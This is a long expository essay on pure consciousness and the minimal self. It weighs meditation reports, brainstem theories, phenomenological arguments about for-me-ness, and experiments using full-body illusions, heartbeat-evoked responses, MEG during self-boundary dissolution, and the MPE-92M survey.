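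The conflict with Metzinger may be smaller than it looks, because "timeless" can mean having no sense of succession or no sense of time at all. Meditation teachers are not precise about this. Bob Roth, who teaches Transcendental Meditation, says many meditators find that time passes quickly, which suggests they still have some sense of time. Alan Wallace, who teaches Tibetan Buddhist meditation, describes degrees of timelessness and says time stops completely only in states much deeper than the one most students aim for.

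### Whether anything is left in an empty experience

Most early writers on pure consciousness described it as literally empty of content. The philosopher Walter Stace, who surveyed mystics from many religions in 1960, described a state in which all particular content is gone but the person stays awake. According to Stace, the consciousness that emerges has "no content except itself". Forman later called such a state a *pure consciousness event* and defined it as "a wakeful but contentless (non-intentional) consciousness". In philosophy, *non-intentional* means not about anything.

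In a 1986 report by Forman, a meditator had been sitting alone all morning when somebody knocked at the door. The meditator heard the knock clearly and realised that there had been no mental content for some time before it, but had no sensation of waking up. The lack of that sensation is some evidence against sleep. But the meditator judged "I was awake" only after the knock, and a lapse in consciousness that ended without a sensation of waking up might leave the same impression.

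Jonathan Shear, a philosopher and advocate of Transcendental Meditation, argued in 1990 that pure awareness lacks even abstract content such as bliss, but by 2007 allowed that an experience might be so subtle and abstract that people naturally call it contentless even though it has some content. Metzinger goes further, arguing that if pure awareness represents alertness, then it is about something, and meditators who call it contentless are mistaken. Their mistake is understandable because they notice that every ordinary object is missing and do not recognise what remains as an object.

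In *Pure consciousness reveals a boundless reality beyond objects*, the philosopher Itay Shani holds to the older view, describing a consciousness free of objects, perspective and particular qualities, which language can approach only through negation and metaphor. This would explain why the reports are vague. It also makes the claim very hard to check, because any positive detail a meditator adds can be attributed to the limits of language.

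This dispute is partly about the word "content". Forman uses it to mean whatever an experience is about. In that sense an objectless calm has no content, and contentless experience may be fairly common. Many of his critics use the word for any quality that contributes to what an experience is like, which includes calm and silence. A contentless experience in this second sense would be like nothing to have, so it would hardly count as an experience. Even once the two meanings are separated, people still disagree about whether pure awareness represents anything and whether it has any felt quality besides being awake.

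Steven Katz, a scholar of religion, raised a more radical objection in 1978. He denied that anybody has pure experiences, unshaped by concepts and beliefs. On his view, a mystic's tradition shapes the experience itself as well as the words used to describe it later. A Buddhist who has spent years learning to expect emptiness therefore experiences emptiness, while a Christian who has spent years preparing to meet God experiences a meeting with God.

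Forman replied that meditation works by making people temporarily forget the concepts they have learned. If a state has no content, there is nothing in it for a tradition to shape. This reply assumes the point in dispute. But Katz's evidence does not establish his conclusion either, because a tradition could lead people to a state without being part of it. Shani adds that mystical experiences also come unprompted to people with no religious setting or spiritual aims. That counts against a narrow version of Katz's claim, in which specifically religious training is responsible, but not against a broad one, since everyone has learned a language and concepts from other people.

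### Three traditions compared

If contentless experiences really lacked all content, they should be identical, because they would have nothing to differ in. Woods, Windt and Carter (2022), in *Evidence synthesis indicates contentless experiences in meditation are neither truly contentless nor identical*, tested this against what teachers have written about three practices with very different methods.

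| Practice | What the meditator does | How teachers describe the state it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Shamatha, a Tibetan Buddhist practice, as Alan Wallace teaches it | Trains attention on an object such as the breath, corrects restlessness and dullness, and at an advanced stage lets the object go | Attention can rest on the emptiness for four hours or more without wavering or dulling |
| Transcendental Meditation, which Maharishi Mahesh Yogi began promoting in the 1950s | Silently repeats a mantra until awareness of it falls away | Meditators drift in and out of the state during a session |
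| Stillness Meditation, which the psychiatrist Ainslie Meares designed in the 1960s to relieve anxiety and pain | Sits in the correct posture and makes no effort to do anything | Meditators drift in and out; the shallower forms include very dull perceptions |

Woods, Windt and Carter (2020) meant the procedure in *Silence in Shamatha, Transcendental, and Stillness Meditation* to prevent the usual picking of favourite quotations. They selected eight experts and 135 of their publications, copied out the passages on technique and experience, and sorted these by the feature each described, such as "no thoughts" or "stillness". The resulting tables run to 194 pages. The researchers then asked whether the three practices were the same, different or impossible to compare on each feature.

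The texts describe 65 features of the state, 51 of which appear in all three practices. The state is the same in 14 respects and differs in four. In all three practices, the meditator is conscious and awake, has no thoughts, concepts, images or memories, exercises no deliberate control, and recognises the state only on coming out of it. For the other 47 features, either the texts are too vague to compare or the feature is missing from at least one tradition. All three sets of teachers mention calm, for example, but their books don't make clear whether it is the same calm.

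Woods and colleagues conclude that in many and perhaps most cases these states are not truly contentless, because teachers in all three traditions also describe calm, freedom, wholeness, security and well-being. They count any felt quality as content, so their definition guaranteed some content once they accepted that the meditators were having an experience. The length and variety of the list are more informative, because feeling safe and whole is much more than being awake. Anyone who holds that only wakefulness remains has to explain why teachers keep mentioning these other qualities. The teachers may be describing the pleasant feelings just after the state, or failing to distinguish shallower states from deeper ones.

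The conclusion that the states are not identical has weaker support. One of the four differences arises because Stillness Meditation defines its goal more loosely, allowing very dull perceptions where the other two practices allow none. The other three concern how stable and vivid attention is and how well it balances arousal with relaxation. Two people might be in the same state, one for ten seconds and the other for four hours, so a difference in stability alone does not show that the experiences feel different. Teachers of two of the practices rarely use the word "vividness". Woods and colleagues infer that the states these two produce are less vivid partly from the fact that their techniques do less to overcome dullness.

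The techniques do differ a great deal. In a companion paper, *The path to contentless experience in meditation*, Woods, Windt and Carter (2022) found that Shamatha involves more focusing, more monitoring and less tolerance of a wandering mind than the other two practices, and that its goal is much slower and harder to reach. If all three practices led to the same state, Shamatha would seem a very inefficient way to reach it. Its teachers would say that it leads to a different state, but they would have a reason to say so even if it didn't.

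The comparison also bears on Katz's claim. Stillness Meditation is secular and comes from a clinic, yet its teachers describe much the same silence as a Tibetan Buddhist does. This is some evidence that the traditions share a common experience, though not strong evidence, because all eight experts are modern authors writing for modern readers and may have picked up the same vocabulary. Wallace partly agrees with Katz. He thinks that concepts persist even when a meditator notices none, and that they can make outwardly similar states of pure consciousness significantly different.

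"Contentless" is too coarse a label for research. Investigators who average brain recordings from people trained in different practices should ask each participant separately about perception, feeling, time and the steadiness of attention.

### Raw feeling and the brainstem

Everything so far concerns what remains when an adult with a healthy brain removes as much as possible from experience. Supporters of a rival approach ask how much of the brain can be lost before consciousness disappears. They think the most basic form of consciousness is feeling, such as pain, hunger or comfort, and that the brainstem produces it. The brainstem is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, and it evolved long before the large, folded human cortex.

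The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker made the best-known case that the brainstem can support consciousness in 2007, drawing on children with *hydranencephaly*. In this condition, most of the cerebral hemispheres are destroyed before birth, often because the blood supply fails, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem is usually left largely intact. Merker spent a week with five families of such children and studied what many other parents had written about theirs. The children were severely disabled and could not speak, but they were awake and often alert. They smiled and laughed, cried and arched their backs when upset, and responded differently to familiar people and favourite tunes.

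Merker argued that the upper brainstem already brings together the information an animal needs to act: where things are, which of its needs is most pressing, and what it could do next. He suggested that this is enough for a simple experience of being in a world. Earlier observations from surgery supported this view, since patients under local anaesthetic had remained conscious while surgeons removed large areas of their cortex. Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, who also trace consciousness to the brainstem, put more emphasis on raw feeling as its original form.

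Another argument is that electrically stimulating the cortex very rarely causes pain. Before operating on people with epilepsy, surgeons sometimes apply a weak current to the cortex while the patient is awake, to learn what each part does. Depending on the place, patients twitch, feel tingling, see flashes or hear sounds. If the cortex generated painful feeling, one might expect the current to cause pain more often.

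Each of these arguments is open to objection. Many children with hydranencephaly keep fragments of cortex, which might support some experience. Merker replied that the surviving fragments do not match the children's abilities, since they tend to hear better than they see although visual cortex is more likely to be spared. A brainstem that has developed without a cortex may also take on functions it does not have in other people. The most serious objection is that smiling and crying may not require experience. Parents know their children better than visitors do, but they also have a strong motive to interpret this behaviour as a sign of experience.

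The surgical patients never lost the whole cortex at once, so the remaining cortex could have kept them conscious. The rare places where stimulation does cause pain cluster in and around the posterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. This suggests that the cortex does have a part in pain. Stimulation elsewhere may cause no pain because the current is too crude to reproduce the pattern of activity that pain needs.

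Both sides accept that severe damage to the upper brainstem can cause coma, but this doesn't show that the brainstem produces experience, since it may only enable other parts of the brain to do so. Metzinger has suggested that the signal behind pure awareness comes from the arousal system, which starts in the brainstem and keeps the cortex awake. In his account, the brainstem supplies the alertness, and the experience is the brain's model of that alertness. In Merker's account, the brainstem can support experience without the cortex.

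The evidence from hydranencephaly is therefore good reason to treat these children as if they feel, because wrongly assuming that they don't could do great harm, but it does not establish that they do. Nor would it identify the experience with the least content. If a child laughing at a favourite tune is conscious, the child hears the tune and enjoys it, which is more than Forman's meditator reported before the knock at the door.

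The two approaches conflict at one point. If feeling is the basis of all consciousness, every experience should include at least a trace of comfort or unease. Most of the texts that Woods and colleagues collected fit this, since they describe calm and joy. Meares, however, wrote that the deepest state in Stillness Meditation is beyond calm, and asked how anyone who was simply being could be calm. Pauline McKinnon, who teaches the same practice, describes that state as a calm sense of being.

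## The minimal sense of self and how it is tested

A calm sense of being, like the one McKinnon describes, need not be a sense of being *someone*. Many meditators say that at the deepest point nobody in particular was there. Phenomenologists, philosophers who study experience as it seems to the person having it, doubt that this is literally true. They hold that people are aware of every experience as their own before they think about it, which they call *pre-reflective self-awareness*. Jean-Paul Sartre argued for this view in the 1930s and 1940s, and its best-known defenders today are Dan Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher.

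Sartre gives the example of someone counting the cigarettes in a case. The person is attending to the cigarettes and not thinking "I am counting", but can say so at once if asked what they are doing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, Gallagher and Zahavi argue that people can reflect on such an activity only because they were already aware of it while it went on. This awareness does not make the counting a second object alongside the cigarettes. Zahavi calls this awareness *for-me-ness*. It is more like the difference between living through one's own sadness and noticing someone else's, and is not a quality like sourness, which some experiences have and others lack. Zahavi considers it the most basic form of self and thinks any animal that feels anything has it.

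The quick answer is not strong evidence for this. It shows that the person counting had the information as soon as they were asked, but people can also say at once which town they live in without having been aware of it a moment earlier. The philosopher Schear rejects this "interview argument", along with Zahavi's other main arguments, and contrasts plain experience with self-conscious experience. On Schear's view, someone absorbed in counting may be aware only of the cigarettes.

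### The regress argument

Phenomenologists also have a more theoretical argument, aimed at higher-order theory. It runs as follows:

1. A mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. Both sides accept this.
2. Suppose that this awareness is a second mental state, directed at the first.
3. If the second state is conscious, the person must be aware of that one too. This takes a third state, then a fourth, and so on without end.
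4. If the second state is unconscious, the series stops. But then two states that are not conscious by themselves somehow produce a conscious one between them, and nobody has explained how.
5. So the awareness is not a second state at all. It belongs to the experience itself.

Since higher-order theorists hold that the second state is normally unconscious, only the complaint in step 4 applies to them. They can answer that things often acquire a property through their relation to something else. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth, although nothing in the woman herself has changed. Phenomenologists find this unconvincing for experience, because a pain seems to hurt by itself and not because of a thought elsewhere in the mind. Each side is relying here on its own sense of what needs explaining.

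The argument also overlooks the possibility that a conscious state represents itself, a view the philosopher Uriah Kriegel develops from an idea of Franz Brentano's. On this view, hearing a tone represents both the tone and the hearing, so no second state is needed. Kriegel thinks the phenomenologists' alternative, an awareness without an object, is too mysterious to accept except as a last resort. Gallagher and Zahavi note that he admits self-representation is far more intimate than ordinary representation, and they wonder how much the two views still differ.

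So the regress argument shows at most that experience does not get its consciousness from a second *conscious* state, not that every experience feels like one's own.

### Who was there to remember?

In *Mindfulness-induced selflessness*, Dor-Ziderman, Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues (2013) asked experienced meditators to describe a state without a self at the centre. One answered, "There was an experience but it had no address". If this description is accurate, it looks like an exception to Zahavi's claim.

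Gallagher and Zahavi reply that it depends on how much one reads into the claim. An experience may include no awareness of a self and no sense of owning the experience, yet still be present to the person having it in a way that it is present to nobody else. Lang and Viertbauer use three terms from the philosopher Marie Guillot to separate these features. *For-me-ness* is a person's awareness of an experience, *me-ness* is awareness of oneself, and *mineness* is awareness of the experience as one's own. The meditator denies me-ness and mineness, but may not be denying for-me-ness.

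This defence works, but it makes the claim much weaker. If for-me-ness requires only that somebody has the experience, it is hard to see what could count as a counterexample. The philosopher Barry Dainton objects that there is no sense of ownership beyond the stream of thoughts, perceptions and feelings. Gallagher and Zahavi answer that they never claimed there was, since for-me-ness is a feature of the stream itself. They may be right, but if so, meditators who say their self disappeared are not contradicting them.

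Remembering an event, as opposed to knowing that it happened, normally means remembering living through it. A sceptic can also argue, then, that if the meditator remembers the selfless minute in this way, a self must have been present during it, and that otherwise the report is a conclusion the meditator drew later, perhaps with help from a teacher's books.

This assumes that a sense of self in a memory must come from the original experience, but memories can differ from the experiences they record. People often picture a childhood event from the outside, with themselves as a child in the scene, although they never saw it that way. If recall can change the point of view, it can presumably also add a sense of self that was missing or leave out one that was present. The psychologist Stanley Klein and the philosopher Shaun Nichols described a patient, R.B., who after a road accident could recall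 scenes in detail and knew they came from his life, but said the memories did not feel like his. He is a single patient, and the change affected his recall, not the original events, but the case suggests that someone can have a memory without a sense of owning it.

A more practical worry is that people may form poor memories when their sense of self is disturbed. In a 2014 experiment, Loretxu Bergouignan, Lars Nyberg and Henrik Ehrsson used a headset to give participants the illusion of being outside their own body during a staged interview. These participants later remembered the interview less well than those who had seen it from their own body. *Body in memory*, a 2026 review, therefore treats the sense of having a body as part of the context in which people store events. A meditator who loses that sense may have had a richer experience than they can later describe.

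The reports still have some value. A report such as "I could not tell where my body was" describes something a person can notice and remember. It deserves more trust as an observation than "There was no subject", which is closer to a theory.

### The parts of the self

Experimenters get round some of this dispute by dividing the sense of self into parts and testing them separately.

| Part | What it is | A case in which it changes |
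|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the body | The sense that a limb or a whole body is one's own | After some strokes, patients insist that their left hand belongs to a doctor or a relative |
| Self-location | The sense of occupying a particular place | In an out-of-body experience, people seem to float above their body |
| Point of view | The place from which the world appears | Some patients seem to see alternately from two bodies |
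| Agency | The sense of causing one's own movements | Someone pushed from behind feels their body move without having moved it |
| For-me-ness | The presence of an experience to the person living through it | None, according to Zahavi |

Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, asked what is enough for the simplest experience of being someone, which they call *minimal phenomenal selfhood*. They proposed three ingredients: identifying with a body as a whole, being located in space and time, and having a *weak* first-person perspective. A weak perspective is purely geometrical, like that of a photograph, which shows a scene from a particular point. A *strong* perspective also requires experiencing oneself as directed at something, as when one attends to a sound. The ability to think about oneself as a subject goes beyond both, and perhaps only humans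 have it.

Agency is not on the list. Blanke and Metzinger think that controlling a body in childhood normally helps a sense of self develop, but that an adult can have one without acting. Their evidence is that location and identification can both change while people are passive. This shows that agency is not what changes in those cases, but it is weaker evidence that somebody could feel like a self with no agency at all, since a passive participant can still direct their attention and knows that they could get up and leave.

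The proposal draws heavily on three rare conditions in which people see a second body of their own. In an *autoscopic hallucination*, the person sees a double but still feels located in their real body, and usually knows that the double is an illusion. In an *out-of-body experience*, the person identifies with an illusory body, usually above the real one, and sees from its position. In *heautoscopy*, the person's felt location and viewpoint may jump between the two bodies, and some patients feel that they are in both places at once. Blanke and Metzinger compared where patients with each condition had brain damage. In twelve people with out-of-body experiences, it was mainly in the right temporo-parietal cortex, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. In ten with heautoscopy, it was mainly on the left side, and in seven with autoscopic hallucinations, it was further back on the right.

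These groups are small, but they show that the three ingredients can separate, to an uncertain extent. In *Breaking the self*, Wiese (2020) explores whether some combinations are logically possible but cannot occur in a human brain.

Minimal phenomenal selfhood differs from Zahavi's minimal self, despite the similar names. A person could lose the sense of having a body, a location and a viewpoint, which make up minimal phenomenal selfhood, and still keep for-me-ness, which is Zahavi's minimal self. Metzinger claims that pure awareness lacks minimal phenomenal selfhood, and an experiment could support that claim without contradicting Zahavi.

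### Full-body illusions

In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and many people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Blanke and Metzinger argue that this is the wrong illusion for studying the self, because someone who experiences it still feels like the same person in the same place.

Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007), in *Video ergo sum*, extended the method to the whole body. Participants wore a headset showing live video of their own back, so that they seemed to be looking at themselves standing a little way ahead. An experimenter stroked their back, and they saw the strokes land on the body in front, either in time with what they felt or with a delay. When the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, participants tended to feel that the body ahead was their own. The experimenter then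 turned off the display, moved them and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing. They stopped too far forward, closer to where they had seen the body.

A different arrangement produced an illusion of being behind oneself. In *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences* (Ehrsson, 2007), participants also saw themselves from the back, but the experimenter touched their real chest out of sight while moving a rod towards a point just below the cameras. They felt as if they were sitting where the cameras were. When the experimenter swung a hammer at the empty space where this illusory body would be, the skin of the 12 participants conducted electricity better, as it does when people are afraid. *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness* (Lenggenhager, 2009) compared the two arrangements with participants lying down and found that they felt they were wherever they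 saw the touch. The place where they felt they were could therefore differ both from the place where they saw their body and from the place they were looking from.

It is hard to know whether participants feel any of this or only say so, because they can easily tell the matching strokes from the mismatching ones and guess what the experimenter expects. In 2020 the psychologist Peter Lush and colleagues found that people who respond more to hypnotic suggestion also report a stronger rubber-hand illusion. Ehrsson and others replied that these people also give higher ratings when the strokes are out of time, so the difference between the conditions does not depend on suggestibility. *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation* found that suggestion and expectation can produce another kind of bodily report, in which some people who have lost a hand say they feel touch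 on it when somebody touches them elsewhere on the body.

Measures that do not ask about the illusion help somewhat. In *Keeping in touch with one's self* (Aspell, 2009), participants judged where on their back they felt a vibration while lights flashed on the body they saw. Lights in the wrong place interfered more when the stroking they saw matched the stroking they felt, but only if they were looking at a body rather than an object of the same size. This is hard to fake, because few participants would know which errors to make. Asking participants to walk back to their starting place has worked less well. *Predicting the bodily self in space and time*, a 2024 study, found no significant shift with that method, although its other measures all showed large effects. People judge distances poorly in virtual reality, and the walk tests their memory for places as well as their sense of location.

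Newer studies often show participants a mannequin from a first-person viewpoint, so that when they look down they see its body in place of their own. *Bodily illusion enhances subjective fear of safety-margin violations surrounding the bodily self* (2025) found that this illusion made people report more fear when something came too close to the artificial body. This makes it more plausible that they identify with the mannequin, though the evidence still relies on self-report.

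Full-body illusions therefore change identification and location, and to some extent point of view. The changes are only partial because participants standing in a laboratory always remain aware that they have a body somewhere.

### Heartbeats

Some researchers look for the basis of the self inside the body. With every heartbeat, the brain receives signals from its own heart and no other. The neuroscientist Catherine Tallon-Baudry and colleagues have proposed that these signals help to mark experiences as belonging to one subject. To test this, researchers record the heart and the brain together, line up the brain recordings by the peak of each heartbeat and average them. Averaging tends to cancel out activity unrelated to the heart, leaving the *heartbeat-evoked response*.

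The finding closest to bare experience concerns vision. *The Mind From Within*, a 2026 review, reports that the size of the brain's response to the heartbeat just before a faint striped pattern appeared predicted whether people consciously saw it. The pattern has nothing to do with the self, so the result fits the idea that the heart contributes to the existence of a subject who sees at all. The result could also arise because an alert brain is better both at seeing faint patterns and at registering the heart. People also find it harder to detect a visual stimulus that appears in time with their heartbeat. Damage to the front of the insula, a region that receives signals from inside the body, removes this effect.

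Other experiments concern thoughts. *Is the cardiac monitoring function related to the self* (Babo-Rebelo, Wolpert and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the "I" who acts or perceives in a thought from the "Me" whom the thought is about. "I must catch the bus" mainly involves the "I", while "I'm too shy" mainly involves the "Me". Earlier recordings from outside the head had shown that the brain's responses to heartbeats varied with both, in different parts of a network along the brain's midline. The 2016 study confirmed the pattern with electrodes inside patients' brains, though the detailed evidence came from only two patients. In *Neural responses to heartbeats distinguish self from other during imagination*, participants imagined a scene from their own position or from a friend's, and their responses to heartbeats differed between the two in midline regions towards the back of the brain.

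The brain's response to the heartbeat also changes during full-body illusions. *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* describes an EEG experiment in which the response between 250 and 305 milliseconds after the heartbeat varied with how strongly people identified with the body they saw. Electrodes inside the insula later recorded a related change between 217 and 367 milliseconds.

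The main technical problem is that the heart produces its own electrical field, which reaches sensors on the head while they are recording the brain's response. A slight change in the heartbeat could therefore be mistaken for a change in that response. The imagination study checked for this and for changes in heart rate. Electrodes inside the brain reduce the problem further.

Arousal and attention are harder to remove. In *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal*, Braun, Shareef-Trudeau and colleagues (2025) asked 51 adults, at irregular intervals while their minds wandered, how aroused they felt. The heartbeat response varied with their answers. Imagining oneself may be more arousing than imagining a friend, so the imagination study also had to show that its result did not depend on how arousing the scenes were. According to *I sync, therefore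 I am*, a 2026 review, the response also grows when people attend to their bodies, and its timing and place on the scalp differ from study to study. This variation gives researchers a lot of freedom to find an effect somewhere.

The method measures how the brain processes one signal from the body, the heartbeat. There is fairly good evidence that this processing varies with self-related thought. The idea that it makes an experience one's own is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to change the brain's response to the heart and check whether anything about the experience changes besides its intensity.

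### Meditators who dissolve the boundary

Illusions can change where the self seems to be, and some meditators say they can suspend the sense of self. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues used MEG to test 12 of these meditators, who had practised for an average of 11,225 hours. In the scanner, they were asked to think about what characterised them, to experience what was happening to them at that moment, and to experience what was happening "when you are not in the center". They followed each instruction three times, for 30 seconds at a time.

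When the meditators stopped thinking about their own character and attended to the present, fast brain activity from 60 to 80 hertz fell, mostly towards the front of the brain. When they then stopped placing the self at the centre of their experience, power in the beta band, from 13 to 25 hertz, fell by about a tenth. This second decrease occurred in several areas, including the inner surface at the back of the brain and the parietal lobes on both sides.

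The researchers also sorted the meditators' descriptions of the selfless state into three kinds, had 12 outside readers check the sorting, and dropped two descriptions on which the readers disagreed. The four meditators who described an experience without an owner had a larger fall in beta power than the remaining six in part of the right parietal lobe and in the left thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. These four were also the most experienced meditators, so the difference could come from their years of practice and not from the lack of an owner, and the group is too small to separate the two explanations.

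There was no good control condition either. "When you are not in the center" is itself a suggestion, and trying to follow a puzzling instruction differs from ordinary attention in many ways. Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues (2024) dealt with several of these problems in *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*. They registered their plan in advance, recorded 46 meditators and compared two kinds of meditation. According to *Decoding the Self* (Röhr, Atad and colleagues, 2025), participants let go of the boundary between themselves and the world in one condition, and kept it clear in the other by concentrating on particular sensations in the body. They alternated between the two every minute, ten minutes in all, with rest periods before, between and after the blocks.

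Power in the upper beta band fell during dissolution. The fall in the posterior medial cortex, on the inner surface at the back of the brain, came mainly from participants who described the most radical changes, including the loss of agency and of any located point of view. The size of the change was related to lifetime practice and to the depth of the state, which the researchers judged from detailed interviews, but not to scores on standard questionnaires. The result suggests that studies relying on questionnaires alone may miss the relevant differences, since participants can only choose among fixed phrases and nobody asks what they mean by a word like "boundless".

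The interviews covered location, agency, point of view, attention, bodily sensation and pleasantness. *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation* found that these mostly changed together, and that "letting go", which relaxes both attention and the sense of agency, seemed to deepen the state. This helps explain the experience but makes the brain result harder to interpret, because the control condition required focused attention to the body, while dissolution required relaxing it. The fall in beta power might therefore reflect relaxed attention, or less attention to bodily sensations, rather than anything specific to the self. All the participants had also taken the same three-week course on self-boundaries with the same teacher, so they had learned a common way of describing the expected experience.

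The studies only partly agree on the frequency of the effect. It peaked at 27 hertz in the 2024 study and in *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain*, an earlier study of one expert and then ten other meditators. But the 2013 study found its effect below 25 hertz and no significant change in the band just above.

Röhr and colleagues reanalysed the 41 complete recordings from the 2024 study. They trained a program to guess which state a participant was in from a short stretch of recording. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

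| Measure used for the guess | Dissolution or rest? | Dissolution or kept boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Power around 27 hertz, one-second stretches | 54.1% | 50.7% (no better than chance) |
| Signal complexity, four-second stretches | 63.5% | 53.8% |

These figures are for a program trained and tested on the same person. Signal complexity here means the number of distinct patterns in the recording. A program tested on people it had not been trained on was worse at telling dissolution from rest, scoring 56.6% when it used complexity.

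The drop from the first column to the second suggests that much of what separates dissolution from rest is common to both kinds of meditation, so studies that compare selfless states only with rest will exaggerate how much their findings have to do with the self. Röhr and colleagues add that the two meditation states may also have looked alike because the short alternations let one carry over into the next. Their result does not refute the 2024 finding, since averaging several minutes from 46 people can reveal a difference too small to see in one second. But Röhr and colleagues also found no relation between the program's success and the depth of dissolution in the interviews. They suggest that combining signals from the whole brain may have hidden a local effect.

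Agency can be tested more directly, because the brain normally responds less to a sound that a person has caused than to the same sound from elsewhere. If meditators lose the sense of acting, this suppression should weaken. *Action without agent, but with awareness* (2026) tested this in 46 experienced meditators, who pressed a button in the MEG scanner. Dissolution did not significantly change suppression across the group. Participants said they only partly reached the deep states during the task, which required them to keep pressing a button. Those who reported deeper meditation showed *more* suppression, the opposite of the expected result. Perhaps suppression depends on the brain's prediction of the sound, which can continue after the feeling of being the agent has gone.

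The regions involved are at least plausible. Millière and colleagues (2018) note in *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* that the temporo-parietal junction has been implicated in out-of-body experiences, in meditators' loss of their sense of location and in the dissolving of the self that people report on LSD. They speculate that beta activity there carries the brain's expectations about where the body is, and that these expectations weaken as the boundary fades. If so, MEG is detecting something about the *located, bodily* self.

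### Interviews about self-disorder

Some people lose part of the sense of self without wanting to. The law professor Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, has described a childhood episode in which sights, sounds and thoughts no longer belonged together and her sense of "me" became hazy. Psychiatrists in the phenomenological tradition think such *self-disorder* is central to schizophrenia and often begins before hallucinations or delusions.

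Their main instrument is the Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience (EASE), which the psychiatrist Josef Parnas and colleagues published in 2005. This 57-item interview covers the stream of thought, the sense of being present, the body, the boundary with other people and the person's general outlook on existence. The interviewer asks for concrete examples and does not accept a bare yes. One item concerns thoughts that seem anonymous, as if the person had not produced them, although the person knows the thoughts occurred in their own mind. Studies have repeatedly found higher scores in people with schizophrenia than in people with bipolar disorder.

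It is less certain what the scale detects. "I'm not really here" can express an altered sense of self, exhaustion or despair. An interviewer who asks about strange experiences and offers examples may also suggest an answer, particularly to somebody who has long struggled to describe what is wrong. Zahavi co-wrote the scale, and its items reflect the phenomenologists' view of what a self is, so high scores cannot independently confirm that view.

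Meditators and patients sometimes describe their experiences in similar words, and Röhr and colleagues suggest that meditation might serve as a safe model for disorders of the self. They also stress the differences. A meditator enters the state deliberately, usually finds it pleasant and can leave it, whereas Saks found hers terrifying and could not leave it.

In these methods, the item about anonymous thoughts is the closest to a question about for-me-ness. Yet a patient who complains of an anonymous thought is the only person who has noticed it. Gallagher and Zahavi similarly argue that a complaint of *thought insertion*, the delusion that someone else is putting thoughts into one's head, makes sense only if the thoughts appear in the patient's own experience. In Guillot's terms, the patient has lost mineness but kept for-me-ness.

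### Whether anything tests for-me-ness

None of these experiments, including the full-body illusion, tests for-me-ness itself. Participants in that illusion are wrong about which body the touch is on, or where it is, but not about who is feeling it. A participant who feels a stroke on the virtual back never wonders whether somebody else is feeling it.

The obstacle is partly methodological. To find what the brain contributes to for-me-ness, researchers would have to compare experiences that have it with experiences that lack it. If Zahavi is right, every experience has it, and removing it would remove the experience. Its neural correlate would then be the same as that of consciousness in general, and a study of the self would have nothing further to find. Even if he is wrong and some experiences do lack it, a person could hardly report one in a way that would convince him. "There was a sound,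 but it was not present to me" is what somebody would say about a sound they had not consciously heard.

The claim that every experience is present to a subject could still gain or lose support indirectly, since a good theory of consciousness might explain why this must be so or why some experiences are exceptions. Until then, researchers can find out whether a meditator lost the sense of their body, their location and their own agency, but not whether the silence was still present to a subject.

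## Collecting reports of awareness without thought

Suppose a meditator's mind falls silent twelve minutes into a half-hour sitting. Asking for a description right away interrupts the state, while asking later means trusting the meditator's memory. Each method of collecting reports is a compromise between these two problems. The methods also differ in how much of the description comes from the investigator's questions.

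| Method | What the participant does | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective questionnaire | Rates a remembered episode on fixed questions | To compare hundreds of people on the same features |
| Phenomenological interview | Describes one remembered episode closely, with an interviewer's help | To learn what happened in what order, and what the person means by a word like "silence" |
| Random beeps | Notes what was in mind just before a beep, then discusses it in an interview | To estimate how common an experience is in daily life |
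| Probes during meditation | Answers a short question whenever a sound interrupts | To match reports with brain recordings at moments the investigator picks |
| Self-initiated ratings | Rates the state after noticing that attention has wandered | To catch states that come and go irregularly, with fewer interruptions |
| Drawn curves | Draws, straight after a sitting, how strong each feature was from minute to minute | To follow how a state builds up and fades |

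### A survey with 92 questions

Gamma and Metzinger designed their questionnaire, the MPE-92M, because earlier studies of pure awareness had mostly collected descriptions without measuring anything. Metzinger drew 92 features from the literature and from conversations with advanced meditators, mostly in the Buddhist traditions of Vipassana and Zen, and he and Gamma turned each feature into a question. In January 2020 Metzinger emailed the survey to committed meditators and asked them to pass it on. The researchers later advertised it to meditation groups through social media. They offered €50 to each of the first 1,000 people to answer every question.

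Respondents first said whether they had ever experienced "pure awareness". Those who said yes chose one episode, preferably one that was especially striking or clearly remembered, and answered all 92 questions about it by moving a slider from 0 to 100. For the question about thoughts, the scale ran from "No" to "Very many". For alertness, it ran from "unconscious" to much more alert than normal, with normal daytime alertness in the middle. Some questions are hard to answer on any scale, such as whether the awareness, on recognising itself, also recognised itself as the awareness present in every past experience.

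| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Submitted a response | 3,627 |
| Answered the screening question | 2,466 |
| Said they had experienced pure awareness | 2,257 |
| Entered the analysis | 1,403 |

Of the others who answered the screening question, 131 said they had never had such an experience and 78 did not understand the term. Gamma and Metzinger required answers to at least 86 of the 92 questions, and most of the people excluded later had given up partway. They kept 17 people who had skipped the screening question but answered the rest. Half of those who remained were over 52, and half had meditated for ten years or more. Almost two thirds answered in German.

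### Finding patterns in the answers

Ninety-two separate averages would be hard to interpret, so Gamma and Metzinger used *factor analysis*, which looks for questions whose answers rise and fall together. For example, people who said they felt very relaxed also tended to say they felt at peace and at ease. A simple explanation is that all three answers depend partly on one underlying quantity, called a factor. The method treats every answer as a weighted sum:

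answer = (weight 1 × factor 1) + … + (weight 12 × factor 12) + a remainder peculiar to that question

A computer finds the weights that best reproduce the correlations among all the questions. On one factor, the weight was 0.76 for feeling relaxed, 0.72 for feeling at peace and at ease, and almost zero for having thoughts. The researchers named each factor based on the questions with large weights, so the names are their interpretation.

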